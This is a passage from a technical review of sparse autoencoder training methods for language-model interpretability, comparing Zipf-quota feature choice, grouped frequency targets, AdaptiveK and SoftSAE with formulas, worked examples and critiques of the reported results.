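$$m_i \propto \frac{1}{(i + \beta)^{\alpha}}$$

Here $i$ is the latent's rank. The exponent $\alpha$ controls how steeply frequency falls with rank, and $\beta$ flattens the curve for the most common latents. For activations the size of GPT-2 small's, $\alpha$ was about 1 and $\beta$ about 6.8. Word frequencies in written English follow a similar curve, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 2.7$.

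The curve fitted well, with an $R^2$ of 0.982 over all ranks and 0.996 for ranks 100 to 20,000. Beyond rank 20,000, latents were active less often than the curve predicts. Ayonrinde treats these latents as underused, but some may represent rare patterns, and a quota taken from the curve would then make them activate too often. The curve was also fitted to SAE latents, whose frequencies depend on how the SAE was trained as well as on the language model.

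An SAE with 6,144 latents, trained in batches of 1,536 tokens with 0.8% of all token–latent pairs active, has a mean L0 of $0.008 \times 6{,}144$, or about 49, and a budget of about 75,500 activations per batch. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 6.8$, the terms $1/(i + 6.8)$ add up to about 6.74, so the quota at rank $i$ is about $11{,}208/(i + 6.8)$.

| Rank | Quota (tokens per batch) | Share of tokens |
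|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,437 | 94% |
| 10 | 667 | 43% |
| 100 | 105 | 6.8% |
| 1,000 | 11 | 0.7% |
| 6,144 | 1.8 | 0.1% |

A uniform quota would give every latent 12 tokens. The Zipf quotas give more than that to about 900 latents and fewer to the other 5,200 or so. They also make some latents dense by design. The 66 most common latents are each active on more than 10% of tokens, and together they account for about 17 of the average token's 49 active latents.

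Uniform quotas handle common patterns badly. Ayonrinde used texts of 64 tokens, so if each text opens with a start-of-text token, a shuffled batch contains about 24 of them, all with the same activation vector. A latent that reproduces this vector can be active on only 12 tokens per batch, so the SAE has to learn the same direction twice or reconstruct identical tokens differently. A pattern on 10% of tokens would need 13 latents.

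### Two phases of training

A Zipf quota depends on a latent's rank, and ranks mean little before the latents are trained. Ayonrinde first trains a mutual choice SAE with both auxiliary losses, aux_k and aux_zipf, and then fine-tunes it under feature choice with squared error alone. Like mutual choice, feature choice avoids L1 shrinkage and needs no straight-through estimator.

The experiments used the residual stream of GPT-2 small at layer 6, with dictionaries of 3,072 to 24,576 latents. Mutual choice and feature choice SAEs both scored higher on loss recovered than TopK SAEs at the same sparsity. Zipf quotas beat uniform quotas by more than 10% on the same measure, a large gap given that nearly any SAE scores well on it.

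That gap probably has two causes. Equal quotas fit real patterns poorly, as the start-of-text example shows. Also, if both versions started from the same mutual choice SAE, the Zipf quotas stayed close to the frequencies its latents already had, while the uniform quotas changed nearly all of those frequencies. Training with uniform quotas from the beginning might have narrowed the gap. For the same reason, the good results of Zipf feature choice may be due in large part to the mutual choice phase.

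The fine-tuning phase also makes the comparison with TopK harder to judge, unless the TopK SAEs received as much extra training. Ayonrinde's summary table lists feature choice as needing no auxiliary losses, which is true only of the second phase.

The same table rates both new methods "Best" and JumpReLU "Better", but Ayonrinde ran only ReLU and TopK SAEs as baselines, so the experiments provide no evidence that either method beats JumpReLU. Ayonrinde left out Gated SAEs because Gao and colleagues had found TopK to be as good or better. The table also lists an L1 penalty for JumpReLU, but JumpReLU penalises the number of active latents.

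The training runs were also short. At 1,536 tokens per step, 10,000 steps cover about 15 million tokens, whereas Bussmann and colleagues trained each SAE on 1 billion. Some of Ayonrinde's runs may have been longer, since training could continue until convergence and larger batches were possible.

### Zero dead latents

Ayonrinde describes feature choice as the first SAE training method, as far as is known, that reliably leaves no dead latents even at large scale. The paper reports these shares of dead latents:

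| Method | About 6,000 latents | 16 million | 34 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 9.0% | over 90% | – |
| Anthropic's later L1 recipe, with resampling | 5.1% | – | 64.7% |
| TopK | 0.0% | 7.0% | – |
| Feature choice | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At the smallest size, TopK also has no dead latents. At the larger sizes, the comparison uses figures from other papers and other language models. The 7.0% comes from the SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4, and the 64.7% comes from an Anthropic SAE trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. These SAEs differ from Ayonrinde's in far more than the sparsity mechanism.

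Feature choice's counts of zero dead latents also follow from its selection rule. A latent with a quota of one token in every batch of 1,536 is active about 6,500 times in 10 million tokens, provided it has a positive score somewhere in each batch, so it can't meet the usual definition of dead. Some token in the batch always scores highest, and even for an untrained latent with a random encoder row, that score would almost certainly be positive.

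A latent that activates regularly gets a gradient from every batch and so has a chance to improve, which is why Makhzani and Frey imposed quotas. But regular activation doesn't show that the latent has learned anything useful. A better test would be to switch off the rarest latents and measure how much worse the reconstruction and the language model's predictions become.

### Small batches cannot honour small quotas

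A quota fixes the number of activations in every batch, but the number of times a pattern occurs varies. This variation hardly matters for common patterns. In a random batch of 1,536 tokens, a pattern present on 94% of them occurs about 1,437 times, with a standard deviation of about 10.

The variation is large for rare patterns. Suppose a pattern occurs twice per batch on average and its latent has a quota of two. If occurrences are independent, the pattern appears exactly twice in only 27% of batches. In 32% it appears more often, and the latent misses some occurrences. In the remaining 41% it appears once or not at all, and the latent has to activate on at least one token without the pattern. If the latent's score on that token is close to zero, the activation does little harm to the reconstruction, but it still counts toward L0 and can confuse anyone trying to interpret the latent.

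A latent that must be active at least once per batch also can't represent a pattern much rarer than one token in 1,536 without false activations. If the pattern occurs on one token in 10,000, about 86% of batches don't contain it, but the latent must still activate in them.

Quotas below one cause a different problem, because Ayonrinde's algorithm rounds every quota down to a whole number. The rarest latent in the earlier calculation gets one token instead of 1.8. If the mean L0 were 20 instead of 49, about 1,600 of the 6,144 latents would have a quota of zero and could never activate, so the rule would produce the dead latents it is meant to prevent.

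Larger dictionaries need much larger batches. With 34 million latents, the same Zipf curve and a mean L0 of 64, the rarest latent's quota reaches one only when the batch contains about 8 million tokens. Ayonrinde acknowledges the issue in a footnote and recommends batches large enough for each latent to activate every few batches. The zero-dead-latents claim depends on a stronger condition, that each latent activates in every batch.

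### Selecting latents without a batch

If a researcher applies the quotas to a new batch after training, whether a latent is active on a token depends on the other tokens in the batch, as with BatchTopK. For example, a latent for chemical terms with a quota of 15 per 1,536 tokens would be active on only 15 of the terms in a chemistry paper of that length, even if the paper contained 300.

For a single token or text, Ayonrinde suggests replacing the batch rule with an estimated threshold, as with mutual choice. Since each latent has its own cut-off under feature choice, it makes sense to estimate a separate threshold for each one. This gives a JumpReLU SAE, in which the chemistry latent could activate on all 300 terms. But unlike thresholds learned in JumpReLU training, these thresholds only reproduce a chosen frequency, whether or not the latent is useful at that point.

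A similar solution exists for mixture-of-experts models. A language model that generates text one token at a time can't rank the current token against later ones, so it can't follow the expert-choice rule exactly. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) instead keeps a running average of each expert's cut-off and sends the expert any token that scores above it, so the choice doesn't depend on the other tokens in the batch.

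It is unclear how much the active count varies between tokens under feature choice. Ayonrinde published the distribution of counts for one example SAE, which is the two-peaked distribution described earlier. There is no direct comparison showing whether adding quotas to mutual choice increases or decreases the variation.

### Frequency targets without quotas

Feature choice seems to have no published replication, and later work has mostly adopted BatchTopK's shared budget instead. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) introduces the closest later method, group bias adaptation. It also controls how often each latent is active, but it adjusts biases instead of ranking tokens.

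Chen and colleagues divide the latents into ten equal groups, whose target frequencies fall by a constant ratio from one group to the next, from 10% of tokens to 0.1%. Every 50 training steps, the algorithm measures how often each latent has been active. It lowers the latent's bias if the frequency is above the group's target and raises it if the frequency is below one in a million. Between those values it leaves the bias unchanged, so the target is only an upper limit, and a latent for a rare pattern doesn't have to activate on unrelated tokens. Because the algorithm also limits how far the bias can fall, a few latents can exceed the highest target when their patterns are very common. Whether a latent is active on a token depends only on its score there, so the method can use the same rule after training.

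They tested the method on the MLP outputs of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, at layers 2, 13 and 26. The SAEs had about 66,000 latents and were trained on 100 million tokens. In every experiment, dividing the latents into ten groups with different targets gave better reconstruction at a given sparsity than using one target for all of them. This agrees with Ayonrinde's finding that equal frequencies are a poor assumption, and the evidence is cleaner because it doesn't depend on fine-tuning an SAE whose latents already had unequal frequencies.

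At equal mean L0, the grouped targets gave about the same reconstruction error as TopK, but their latents were more consistent across training runs. When Chen and colleagues trained three SAEs from different random starting points, strongly activating latents from the grouped targets were more likely than TopK latents to have a close match in the other two runs. L1 SAEs were more consistent still in three of the four comparisons.

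## AdaptiveK: predicting k from a measure of text complexity

With thresholds, shared budgets and quotas, the latents' scores determine how many are active for a token. *AdaptiveK* (Yao, Zhang and Du, 2026) sets that number first. A separate predictor estimates the text's complexity, a formula converts the estimate to $k$, and TopK keeps that many latents.

### Scoring and predicting complexity

Yao and colleagues use GPT-4.1-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, to score the complexity of text from the Pile, a large public collection of web pages, papers and code. They cut the text into passages of 1,024 tokens, which they call contexts, and the model scores each one from 0 to 10, using a weighted average of six ratings. Conceptual density counts for 25%, vocabulary and sentence structure for 20% each, the need for specialist knowledge for 15%, and logical structure and reliance on outside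 context for 10% each. The prompt mentions features such as syllables per word, nested clauses and cultural references.

The SAE doesn't use these scores directly. Instead, a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the entries of an activation vector, learns to predict them:

$$c = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation vector of the context's last token, which can carry information from all the tokens before it. Ridge regression chooses $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ to minimize the squared prediction error plus a penalty on large weights, which limits overfitting.

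On Pythia-70m, the probe was trained on 250,000 contexts and tested on 10,000. Its predictions had a root-mean-square error of 1.41 points and a Pearson correlation of 0.72 with GPT-4.1-mini's scores. A small neural network did only slightly better, with an error of 1.37 and a correlation of 0.74. Yao and colleagues take this as evidence that the language model encodes complexity linearly. The probe worked better on some larger models, with an error of 1.10 on Qwen3-8B.

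A correlation of 0.72 means that the Pythia probe accounts for about half of the variance in the scores. Given the probe's error of 1.41, the scores must have a standard deviation of about 2 points, which is also the error from guessing the average score for every context. The probe reduces that error by less than a third.

### From a complexity score to k

A sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, converts the predicted complexity $c$ into a count:

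$$k = k_{\min} + \frac{k_{\max} - k_{\min}}{1 + e^{-s\left(\frac{c - c_{\min}}{c_{\max} - c_{\min}} - 0.5\right)}}$$

The main experiments use $k_{\min} = 20$ and $k_{\max} = 320$, with complexity scores from 0 to 10. The appendices give the steepness $s$ as 0.6 in one place and 6.0 in another. These values are equivalent if 0.6 applies to the raw score and 6.0 to the score rescaled from 0 to 1, as in the formula. With $s = 6$, the formula reproduces the $k$ of all six example contexts in the paper.

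| Predicted complexity | Value of the sigmoid | $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.047 | 20 + 14 = 34 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 20 + 150 = 170 |
| 10 | 0.953 | 20 + 286 = 306 |

The paper also lists a "base" $k$ of 80 as the value at the middle of the curve, but the formula gives 170 there.

The probe's error matters most for mid-range scores, where the curve is steepest. A context with a score of 5 should get 170 latents, but it gets about 110 if the prediction is 1.41 points too low, or 230 if it is 1.41 points too high. At a score of 9, a prediction that is 1.41 points too low reduces $k$ only from 295 to 268.

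The probe also pulls its predictions toward the average, as any regression with a moderate correlation does. If its predictions were correct, contexts scoring between 0 and 2 would get between 34 and 63 latents. On Pythia-70m, they got an average of 140, while contexts scoring between 8 and 10 got 269.

Yao and colleagues state that the number of active latents on Pythia-160M rises from 103 to 394 with text complexity, which can't be right because the formula never gives more than 320. The figure they refer to shows 103, 91, 194, 159, 294 and 269 active latents for six contexts, so 394 is almost certainly a misprint for 294. An earlier version of the paper, *AdaptiveK Sparse Autoencoders* (Yao and Du, 2025), gives the same wrong number.

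However, TopK activates fewer than $k$ latents if fewer than $k$ have positive scores. In one of the example contexts, $k$ was 298 but only 242 latents were active.

### Three phases of training

Training starts with the probe alone. Yao and colleagues then freeze the probe and train the SAE with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + 0.005\,\frac{\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_1}{\|\mathbf{x}\|_2} + \frac{1}{32}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

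The middle term is an L1 penalty divided by the length of the activation vector, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is an auxiliary loss that revives dead latents. In the final phase, the SAE and the probe train together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} + 0.9\,\Big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}} + \delta\,\big(\|\mathbf{w} - \mathbf{w}_0\|_2 + |b - b_0|\big)\Big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}}$ is the probe's prediction loss, and $\mathbf{w}_0$ and $b_0$ are the probe's values from the first phase. The penalty weight $\delta$ starts at 0.2. The algorithm multiplies it by 0.8 when the probe's loss falls quickly and by 1.2 otherwise, keeping it between 0.01 and 0.5.

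Yao and colleagues say that this penalty stops the reconstruction loss from corrupting the probe. The concern makes sense in principle, because more latents nearly always reduce the reconstruction error. A loss that could change $k$ would therefore tend to raise $k$ for every context, regardless of the text's complexity.

With the formulas as published, though, the reconstruction loss cannot change the probe. Because $k$ is a whole number, a tiny change in predicted complexity almost always leaves the same latents active, so the gradient is zero. The paper describes no substitute gradient like JumpReLU's. Unless the code adds one, the SAE's errors never influence how many latents a context gets, and the penalty only keeps the probe close to its starting point while the prediction loss updates it. In SoftSAE, by contrast, Stępień and colleagues learn $k$ from the reconstruction loss through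 a differentiable version of TopK.

### The L1 term and shrinkage

Yao and colleagues claim that AdaptiveK avoids the shrinkage of L1 SAEs, even though their loss contains an L1 term. By the earlier derivation, this term shrinks an isolated latent by half the sparsity coefficient. The coefficient here is 0.005 divided by the length of the activation vector, so for a vector of length 10 the latent shrinks by 0.00025, which is negligible unless its true value is also tiny.

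On Gemma 2 2B, AdaptiveK's reconstructions were 7% to 9% shorter than the original vectors, but the relative reconstruction bias, $\gamma$, which separates shrinkage from missing components, was 0.9995 with the sigmoid mapping. On Gemma 2 9B, $\gamma$ was between 1.005 and 1.021. These values are close to 1, so the reconstructions show no meaningful shrinkage on either model.

BERT, an older model that processes text in both directions, may be an exception. Its reconstructions were 82% as long as the originals, with a cosine similarity of 0.89. Dividing 0.82 by 0.89 gives a rough estimate of $\gamma$, about 0.92. Yao and colleagues don't discuss the cause, which could be the L1 term or a poor fit to BERT.

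### One k per context, not per token

AdaptiveK trains only on the last token of each context, so its $k$ varies between contexts. The training data contain no two tokens from the same passage, and so don't address whether neighbouring tokens need different numbers of latents.

The trained probe can assign a $k$ to any token, but its training target describes the whole passage, so a perfect probe would give similar values to all the later tokens. If tokens A, B and C from the running example came from the same paragraph, they would get about the same $k$, and AdaptiveK would behave like TopK, keeping A's weak scores to reach $k$.

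Nor can AdaptiveK give the start-of-text token a single latent, because $k$ never falls below 20.

An appendix tests the method at six token positions on Gemma 2 9B. Reconstruction held up well away from the end of the context:

| Token position | $k$ | Fraction of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 267 | 0.787 |
| 100 | 282 | 0.826 |
| 200 | 285 | 0.827 |
| 500 | 285 | 0.820 |
| 800 | 286 | 0.833 |
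| 1000 | 290 | 0.815 |

This shows that an SAE trained only on last tokens can reconstruct other tokens, but not that $k$ adapts to individual tokens. From position 100 to position 1000, $k$ changed by only 8, and Yao and colleagues didn't compare adjacent tokens such as a comma and a technical term. All six values are well above the model's average of 215 on the main test set, so the sample may have been unusually complex text.

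Using only last tokens also leaves little training data. The 250,000 vectors amount to about 15 per latent for an SAE with 16,384 latents, while Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs of the same size on about 61,000 per latent. In batches of 2,048, one pass through AdaptiveK's data takes about 122 training steps, and the joint phase is the last 12 or so. Each context has over 200 active latents, so an average latent would still be active about 3,300 times, but a latent for a rare pattern might be active only a few times.

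Yao and colleagues attribute the small dataset to the cost of scoring contexts with GPT-4.1-mini. However, only the probe needs scores. They point out that one could score a subset of the text and train the SAE on all of it.

### Does complex text need more latents?

The case for AdaptiveK depends on the assumption that text which is harder to read has activation vectors with more components. The formula makes $k$ rise with complexity, so the almost linear rise that Yao and colleagues found shows that the probe works reasonably well. They say that their analysis establishes the assumption, but this result does not show how many latents the contexts need.

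A direct test would be to take an ordinary TopK SAE, find without the predictor the smallest $k$ that reconstructs each vector to a chosen accuracy, and check whether that $k$ rises with the complexity score. The paper reports no such test.

Text complexity may be only weakly related to the number of latents a token needs. Long words and nested clauses make a passage harder for people, but a language model might represent a familiar technical term with one latent. A simple sentence could involve many patterns, such as its topic, tone, language, speaker and position in a dialogue. The complexity score also covers 1,024 tokens, whereas the SAE has to reconstruct the vector of one token, and the same token, such as a full stop, can end both a dense physics paper and a children's story.

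The language model's activations contain the score, at least in part, which could be useful. The probe's direction shows that the model represents something related to difficulty, but it doesn't show how many other directions are active at the same time.

### The comparison with seven baselines

Yao and colleagues trained AdaptiveK on eight language models, from Pythia-70m to the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, and ran smaller tests on BERT and T5. They compared it with TopK, BatchTopK, Gated SAEs, p-annealing, two versions of the L1 SAE, and Matryoshka SAEs, which use BatchTopK to train nested dictionaries of increasing size. The baselines used the same 250,000 vectors and dictionary size as AdaptiveK.

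The AdaptiveK paper reports that its method had lower squared error, higher explained variance and higher cosine similarity than every baseline at equal sparsity. On Gemma 2 2B, AdaptiveK explained 74% to 81% of the variance at the six layers tested, with an average $k$ of about 214 at the default settings. The baselines' results appear only as points on charts, so the size of the advantage is hard to state. None of these three metrics measures how much the reconstruction harms the language model's predictions.

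The paper presents all seven baselines as methods with uniform sparsity, but only TopK fixes the number of active latents for each token. AdaptiveK's advantage over the other six therefore can't come simply from letting that number vary. The paper also describes JumpReLU, the most relevant method with learned thresholds, but leaves it out of the comparison.

The short training run is another difficulty, because methods learn at different speeds and the one that does best after 122 steps may not do best after a billion tokens. Yao and colleagues list the baselines' sparsity settings but not their learning rates or warm-up periods, which can greatly affect the results of so short a run.

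### What happens when k varies more

An appendix contains a better test of whether varying $k$ helps. Yao and colleagues changed the steepness of the sigmoid on Gemma 2 2B. A steeper sigmoid increases the difference in $k$ between simple and complex contexts.

| Steepness $s$ | Range of $k$ | Average $k$ | Fraction of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 143–225 | 188 | 0.738 |
| 4 | 118–267 | 203 | 0.741 |
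| 6 | 96–291 | 214 | 0.743 |
| 8 | 80–304 | 222 | 0.743 |
| 12 | 58–315 | 232 | 0.742 |

They take the table as evidence that the method is robust, but it also suggests that varying $k$ has little effect. The range of $k$ triples in width from the top row to the bottom, while explained variance rises by only 0.004.

Even that small rise may come from the higher average $k$. In another experiment, Yao and colleagues raised $k_{\max}$ from 320 to 480, which increased the average $k$ from 214 to 313 and the explained variance from 0.743 to 0.768. At that rate, the 44 extra latents between $s = 2$ and $s = 12$ should have added about 0.011. The actual gain was smaller, so at an equal average $k$ the wider range probably didn't help and may have hurt slightly. Differences this small could be training noise, but they don't support the idea that matching $k$ to complexity improves reconstruction.

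AdaptiveK may have beaten TopK for some reason other than how it chooses $k$, such as a possible difference in their losses or learning rates. Training AdaptiveK with the same set of $k$ values assigned to contexts at random would show whether this is so, but the paper doesn't include this control.

### SAEBench and interpretability

Yao and colleagues also used five tests from SAEBench, a public benchmark for SAEs. One of them measures feature absorption, which happens when a latent for a general pattern, such as words that begin with S, stays off on certain words because a more specific latent activates instead. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, AdaptiveK's average absorption fraction was 0.014 (zero is best), lower than that of the published SAEs in SAEBench, which were trained on 2,000 times as much data.

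The difference in training data makes this result less impressive. Absorption happens only if the SAE has learned specific latents that can fire in place of general ones, and an SAE with so little training may not have learned many. Absorption also reduces the number of active latents needed, so an SAE that can use over 200 on an average context benefits less from it.

RAVEL, another of the tests, checks whether changing a few latents can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there. AdaptiveK scored about 0.60 for changing the chosen fact, roughly double the scores of other SAEs at similar sparsity, and 0.65 for leaving other facts alone. Some baselines, including p-annealing, matched or beat its combined score of 0.62, but only with more than 1,000 active latents.

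Two tests measured how cleanly latents separate concepts. AdaptiveK did best at removing a misleading association, such as the one between profession and gender, and beat most baselines at affecting one class of text without disturbing the rest. In sparse probing, which measures how well a few latents predict a property of the text, its single best latent reached about 82% of the accuracy of the full set. Matryoshka SAEs scored slightly higher on parts of this test. In all tests except the absorption test, the baselines were trained on the same small amount of data as AdaptiveK.

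There is little direct evidence on interpretability. On one biomedical passage, AdaptiveK's latents responded mainly to technical terms, while those of a TopK SAE with $k = 80$ also responded to words such as "been" and "groups". Yao and colleagues also show four latents that promote related words, including one for "title" and its variants. They don't report an average interpretability score over many latents.

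### Training time

On Gemma 2 2B, training took 11,084 minutes for AdaptiveK and between 13,773 and 13,955 minutes for each baseline, so AdaptiveK took about 20% less time. The paper doesn't explain why. The baselines' times differ by only about 1% despite their different designs, which suggests that most of the time goes into running the language model on the contexts. This step computes a vector for each of the 1,024 tokens in every context, or about 256 million vectors in total, but the method uses only one in 1,024 of them.

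Yao and colleagues estimate that AdaptiveK reduces the training needed by a factor of more than six, because a user of TopK might train six SAEs to compare six values of $k$. But one AdaptiveK SAE doesn't replace those six, because it provides a single set of latents with one average number of active latents per token. The user still has to choose $k_{\min}$, $k_{\max}$ and the steepness. Yao and colleagues had to change $k_{\max}$ and train again to get an average of 313 or 415 instead of 214.

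## SoftSAE: learning to predict k from the reconstruction loss

SoftSAE, which Stępień and colleagues proposed in May 2026, also predicts a count for each input, but its predictor learns from the reconstruction loss instead of from complexity labels like those that Yao and colleagues collected. A network with one hidden layer reads the activation vector and outputs $\hat{k}$, a number between 0 and $k_{\max}$. In the reported settings, $k_{\max}$ is twice the target mean, so with a target of 20 no input can get more than 40 latents. An input can get just one latent, whereas AdaptiveK gives every input at least 20.

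With ordinary TopK, a predictor of $k$ would get no useful gradient from the reconstruction loss, the same problem as in AdaptiveK. For most of training, SoftSAE therefore uses a soft top-k operator, which gives each latent a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights sum to $\hat{k}$. A latent's value is its score times its weight.

### A soft version of TopK

Struski, Bednarczyk and colleagues (2025), in *LapSum*, introduced the operator as a general tool for ranking, sorting and selection. For a token with scores $\pi_i$, the weights are

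$$p_i = L\!\left(\frac{\pi_i - b}{t}\right), \qquad L(u) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}e^{u} & \text{if } u \le 0 \\ 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-u} & \text{if } u > 0 \end{cases}$$

The operator sets the cut-off $b$ so that $\sum_i p_i = \hat{k}$. Exactly one value of $b$ does this, and $\hat{k}$ doesn't have to be a whole number. A latent whose score equals $b$ gets a weight of one half, and the temperature $t$ controls how quickly the weights approach 0 below $b$ and 1 above it.

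The function $L$ is the cumulative distribution function of the Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak. *Fast LapSum* (Antczak, Książek and colleagues, 2026) describes $p_i$ as the probability that a score would stay above $b$ with random Laplace noise added. Struski and colleagues chose this distribution because it gives a formula for $b$ once the scores are sorted, while most other distributions would need a repeated search.

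Take token C from the running example, with $\hat{k} = 3$:

| Score | Weight at $t = 0.5$ | Weight at $t = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.97 | 1.000 |
| 1.8 | 0.87 | 1.000 |
| 1.5 | 0.76 | 0.994 |
| 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.005 |
| 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.001 |
| 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.001 |

Both columns add up to 3, apart from rounding. At the higher temperature, the three weakest latents together take 0.4 of the budget. At the lower temperature, the result is almost the same as TopK with $k = 3$. Antczak and colleagues prove that, for a whole number $k$ and distinct scores, $b$ approaches the midpoint between the $k$-th and the next score as $t$ falls to zero, and the weights become exact ones and zeros.

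### How the reconstruction loss changes k̂

When $\hat{k}$ rises slightly, the extra weight goes mostly to latents near the cut-off. Struski and colleagues show that latent $i$ receives the share

$$q_i = \frac{\min(p_i,\, 1 - p_i)}{\sum_j \min(p_j,\, 1 - p_j)}$$

For token C at $t = 0.1$, the latent with a score of 1.5 gets 48% of any increase and the one with a score of 0.6 gets 39%. The shares add up to one at every temperature, so lowering $t$ concentrates the gradient on fewer latents without making it vanish.

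The chain rule then gives the effect of $\hat{k}$ on the squared error:

$$\frac{\partial \|\mathbf{e}\|_2^2}{\partial \hat{k}} = -2 \sum_i q_i\, \pi_i\, (\mathbf{e} \cdot \mathbf{d}_i)$$

where $\mathbf{e}$ is the reconstruction error. Suppose that tokens A, B and C all have $\hat{k} = 2$ and that $t = 0.1$. Under the same assumptions as in the earlier examples, the derivative is about −2.36 for C and −0.07 for both A and B. Raising $\hat{k}$ by 0.1 would lower the squared error by about 0.24 on C and by less than 0.01 on the others. Training therefore pushes $\hat{k}$ up much harder on C.

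AdaptiveK's published formulas lack this step. SoftSAE's predictor gets a signal about how much another latent would help reconstruct this input with the current dictionary.

### Keeping the average on budget

More latents nearly always lower the reconstruction loss, so training on that loss alone would push $\hat{k}$ toward $k_{\max}$ on every input. To prevent this, SoftSAE penalizes the amount by which the batch mean of $\hat{k}$ exceeds a target $K$.

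The penalty depends only on the mean, so $\hat{k}$ can vary within the batch. The target penalties for JumpReLU SAEs instead apply to each token separately.

A ReLU penalty would be zero up to the target and then rise linearly, so its slope would jump at the target, where training should settle. Suppose that raising the mean by one latent lowers the reconstruction loss by 0.1 and that the penalty has a slope of 1. The total gradient is then −0.1 just below the target, which pushes the mean up, and +0.9 just above it, which pushes the mean down much harder. The predictor keeps crossing the target and getting contradictory updates, which makes training unstable.

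Stępień and colleagues substituted softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. In its standard form, with the mean written as $\bar{k}$, it is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\left(1 + e^{\beta(\bar{k} - K)}\right)$$

They set $\beta$ to 5 and the penalty weight to 1. The penalty's slope now rises gradually from 0 to 1 and equals one half at the target. If the formula counts $\bar{k}$ in latents, a benefit of 0.1 per latent balances the penalty at a mean about 0.44 below the target, and small deviations in either direction produce small corrections.

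Softplus thus leaves a margin below the budget. Stępień and colleagues found that SAEs trained without this margin tended to activate more latents at test time than intended. With it, the measured mean L0 was below the target at all five settings on language-model activations, but above the target at all six settings on image embeddings, by up to 7%. The image SAEs were trained on one collection of pictures and tested on another, which may explain some of the excess. BatchTopK exceeded the target by more at five of those six settings.

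### Information in tiny weights

The budget limits the sum of the weights, not how many latents have a weight above zero. Ten thousand latents with a weight of 0.001 each would use only 10 units of the budget.

Stępień and colleagues found that, even at a low temperature, the SAE learned to exploit this gap by carrying information in tiny non-zero weights. Such an SAE looks sparse by its $\hat{k}$ and reconstructs well, but a hard cut-off removes all the small contributions at once and the reconstruction worsens.

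A low temperature doesn't rule this out, because the weights depend only on the ratio of the scores to $t$. Dividing every score by 10 has the same effect on the weights as multiplying the temperature by 10. If nothing fixes the length of the decoder directions, the SAE can shrink its scores and lengthen the directions to compensate, much as it could to reduce an L1 penalty, and this makes the selection soft again.

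To fix this, SoftSAE freezes the predictor near the end and finishes training with hard top-k. This phase is the last 6,000 of 40,000 steps for images and the last 10,000 of about 146,000 for text. The encoder and decoder must then reconstruct the input without the tiny weights, but the predictor can't adjust. If the soft SAE relied on small weights more for some inputs than for others, the frozen $\hat{k}$ will be too low for those inputs.

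Antczak and colleagues use a different method when they try to fool an image classifier by changing no more than a fixed number of pixels. They apply a hard mask in the forward pass and use the derivative of the soft weights in the backward pass, as a straight-through estimator does. They did not try this on SAEs. An SAE trained this way would have no tiny weights to exploit, but its gradient would not match the loss exactly.

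### Soft weights and shrinkage

While the weights are still soft, they distort activation values. In the table for token C, the score of 1.5 becomes a value of 1.14 at $t = 0.5$, a loss of 24%, while the score of 2.5 loses 3%. Unlike the L1 penalty, which takes the same amount from every active latent, the soft operator takes most from latents near the cut-off. It also gives the weight it removes to latents that should be off.

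The distortion is probably small for most of training. Stępień and colleagues lower the temperature to 0.0001 and list only 1,000 annealing steps for images and 2,500 for text. At that temperature, a latent loses more than 1% of its value only if its score is within about 0.0004 of the cut-off. More latents could fall within that range if the encoder shrinks its scores, since the gaps between them shrink too.

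After the switch to hard top-k, each selected latent keeps its full score. The loss doesn't penalise the size of values, so nothing in this final phase directly causes shrinkage. The phase also gives the encoder time to correct any scale it learned under soft weights. The results tables don't include relative reconstruction bias, which would confirm this.

### Reconstruction on images and text

Stępień and colleagues tested SoftSAE on image embeddings from CLIP, a model that represents images and captions as vectors in a shared space, and on residual-stream activations at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. CLIP produces one vector per image, so $k$ varies between images. The SAEs had 4,096 latents for CLIP and 16,384 for Gemma. The baselines were TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs.

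The table gives the fraction of variance explained, with the mean L0 in brackets.

| Activations | Target | SoftSAE | BatchTopK | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60 | 0.865 (62.6) | 0.867 (61.9) | 0.863 (60) |
| CLIP | 140 | 0.935 (149.3) | 0.943 (152.8) | 0.933 (140) |
| CLIP | 260 | 0.978 (268.3) | 0.985 (274.3) | 0.980 (260) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 20 | 0.821 (18.0) | 0.831 (19.5) | 0.828 (20) |
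| Gemma 2 2B | 80 | 0.874 (74.4) | 0.882 (75.6) | 0.882 (80) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 320 | 0.920 (302.4) | 0.928 (302.3) | 0.927 (320) |

Rows with the same target are not quite fair comparisons because the mean L0 differs between methods. On Gemma at a target of 20, SoftSAE used 1.5 fewer latents on average than BatchTopK. Interpolating between BatchTopK's results suggests that it would have explained about 0.828 of the variance with 18 latents, which leaves a gap of around 0.007. At a target of 320, the two methods had almost the same mean L0, and BatchTopK was ahead by 0.008.

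On CLIP, the same interpolation of Stępień and colleagues' table puts BatchTopK ahead of SoftSAE at all six targets, by roughly 0.002 to 0.006, although they write that SoftSAE slightly outperforms it. At targets of 180 and above, SoftSAE also explained slightly less variance than TopK while using more latents.

These differences are small, and SoftSAE usually matched or beat Matryoshka SAEs. But in theory, an adaptive $k$ should give better reconstruction than a fixed $k$ at equal sparsity, and SoftSAE did not achieve this on either model.

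### Absorption, splitting and probe tests

Four measures from *SAEBench* test the latents themselves. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) warn that many of the benchmark's scores change with the number of active latents, and recommend comparing methods at several values between 20 and 200. The Gemma results cover that range and one target beyond it.

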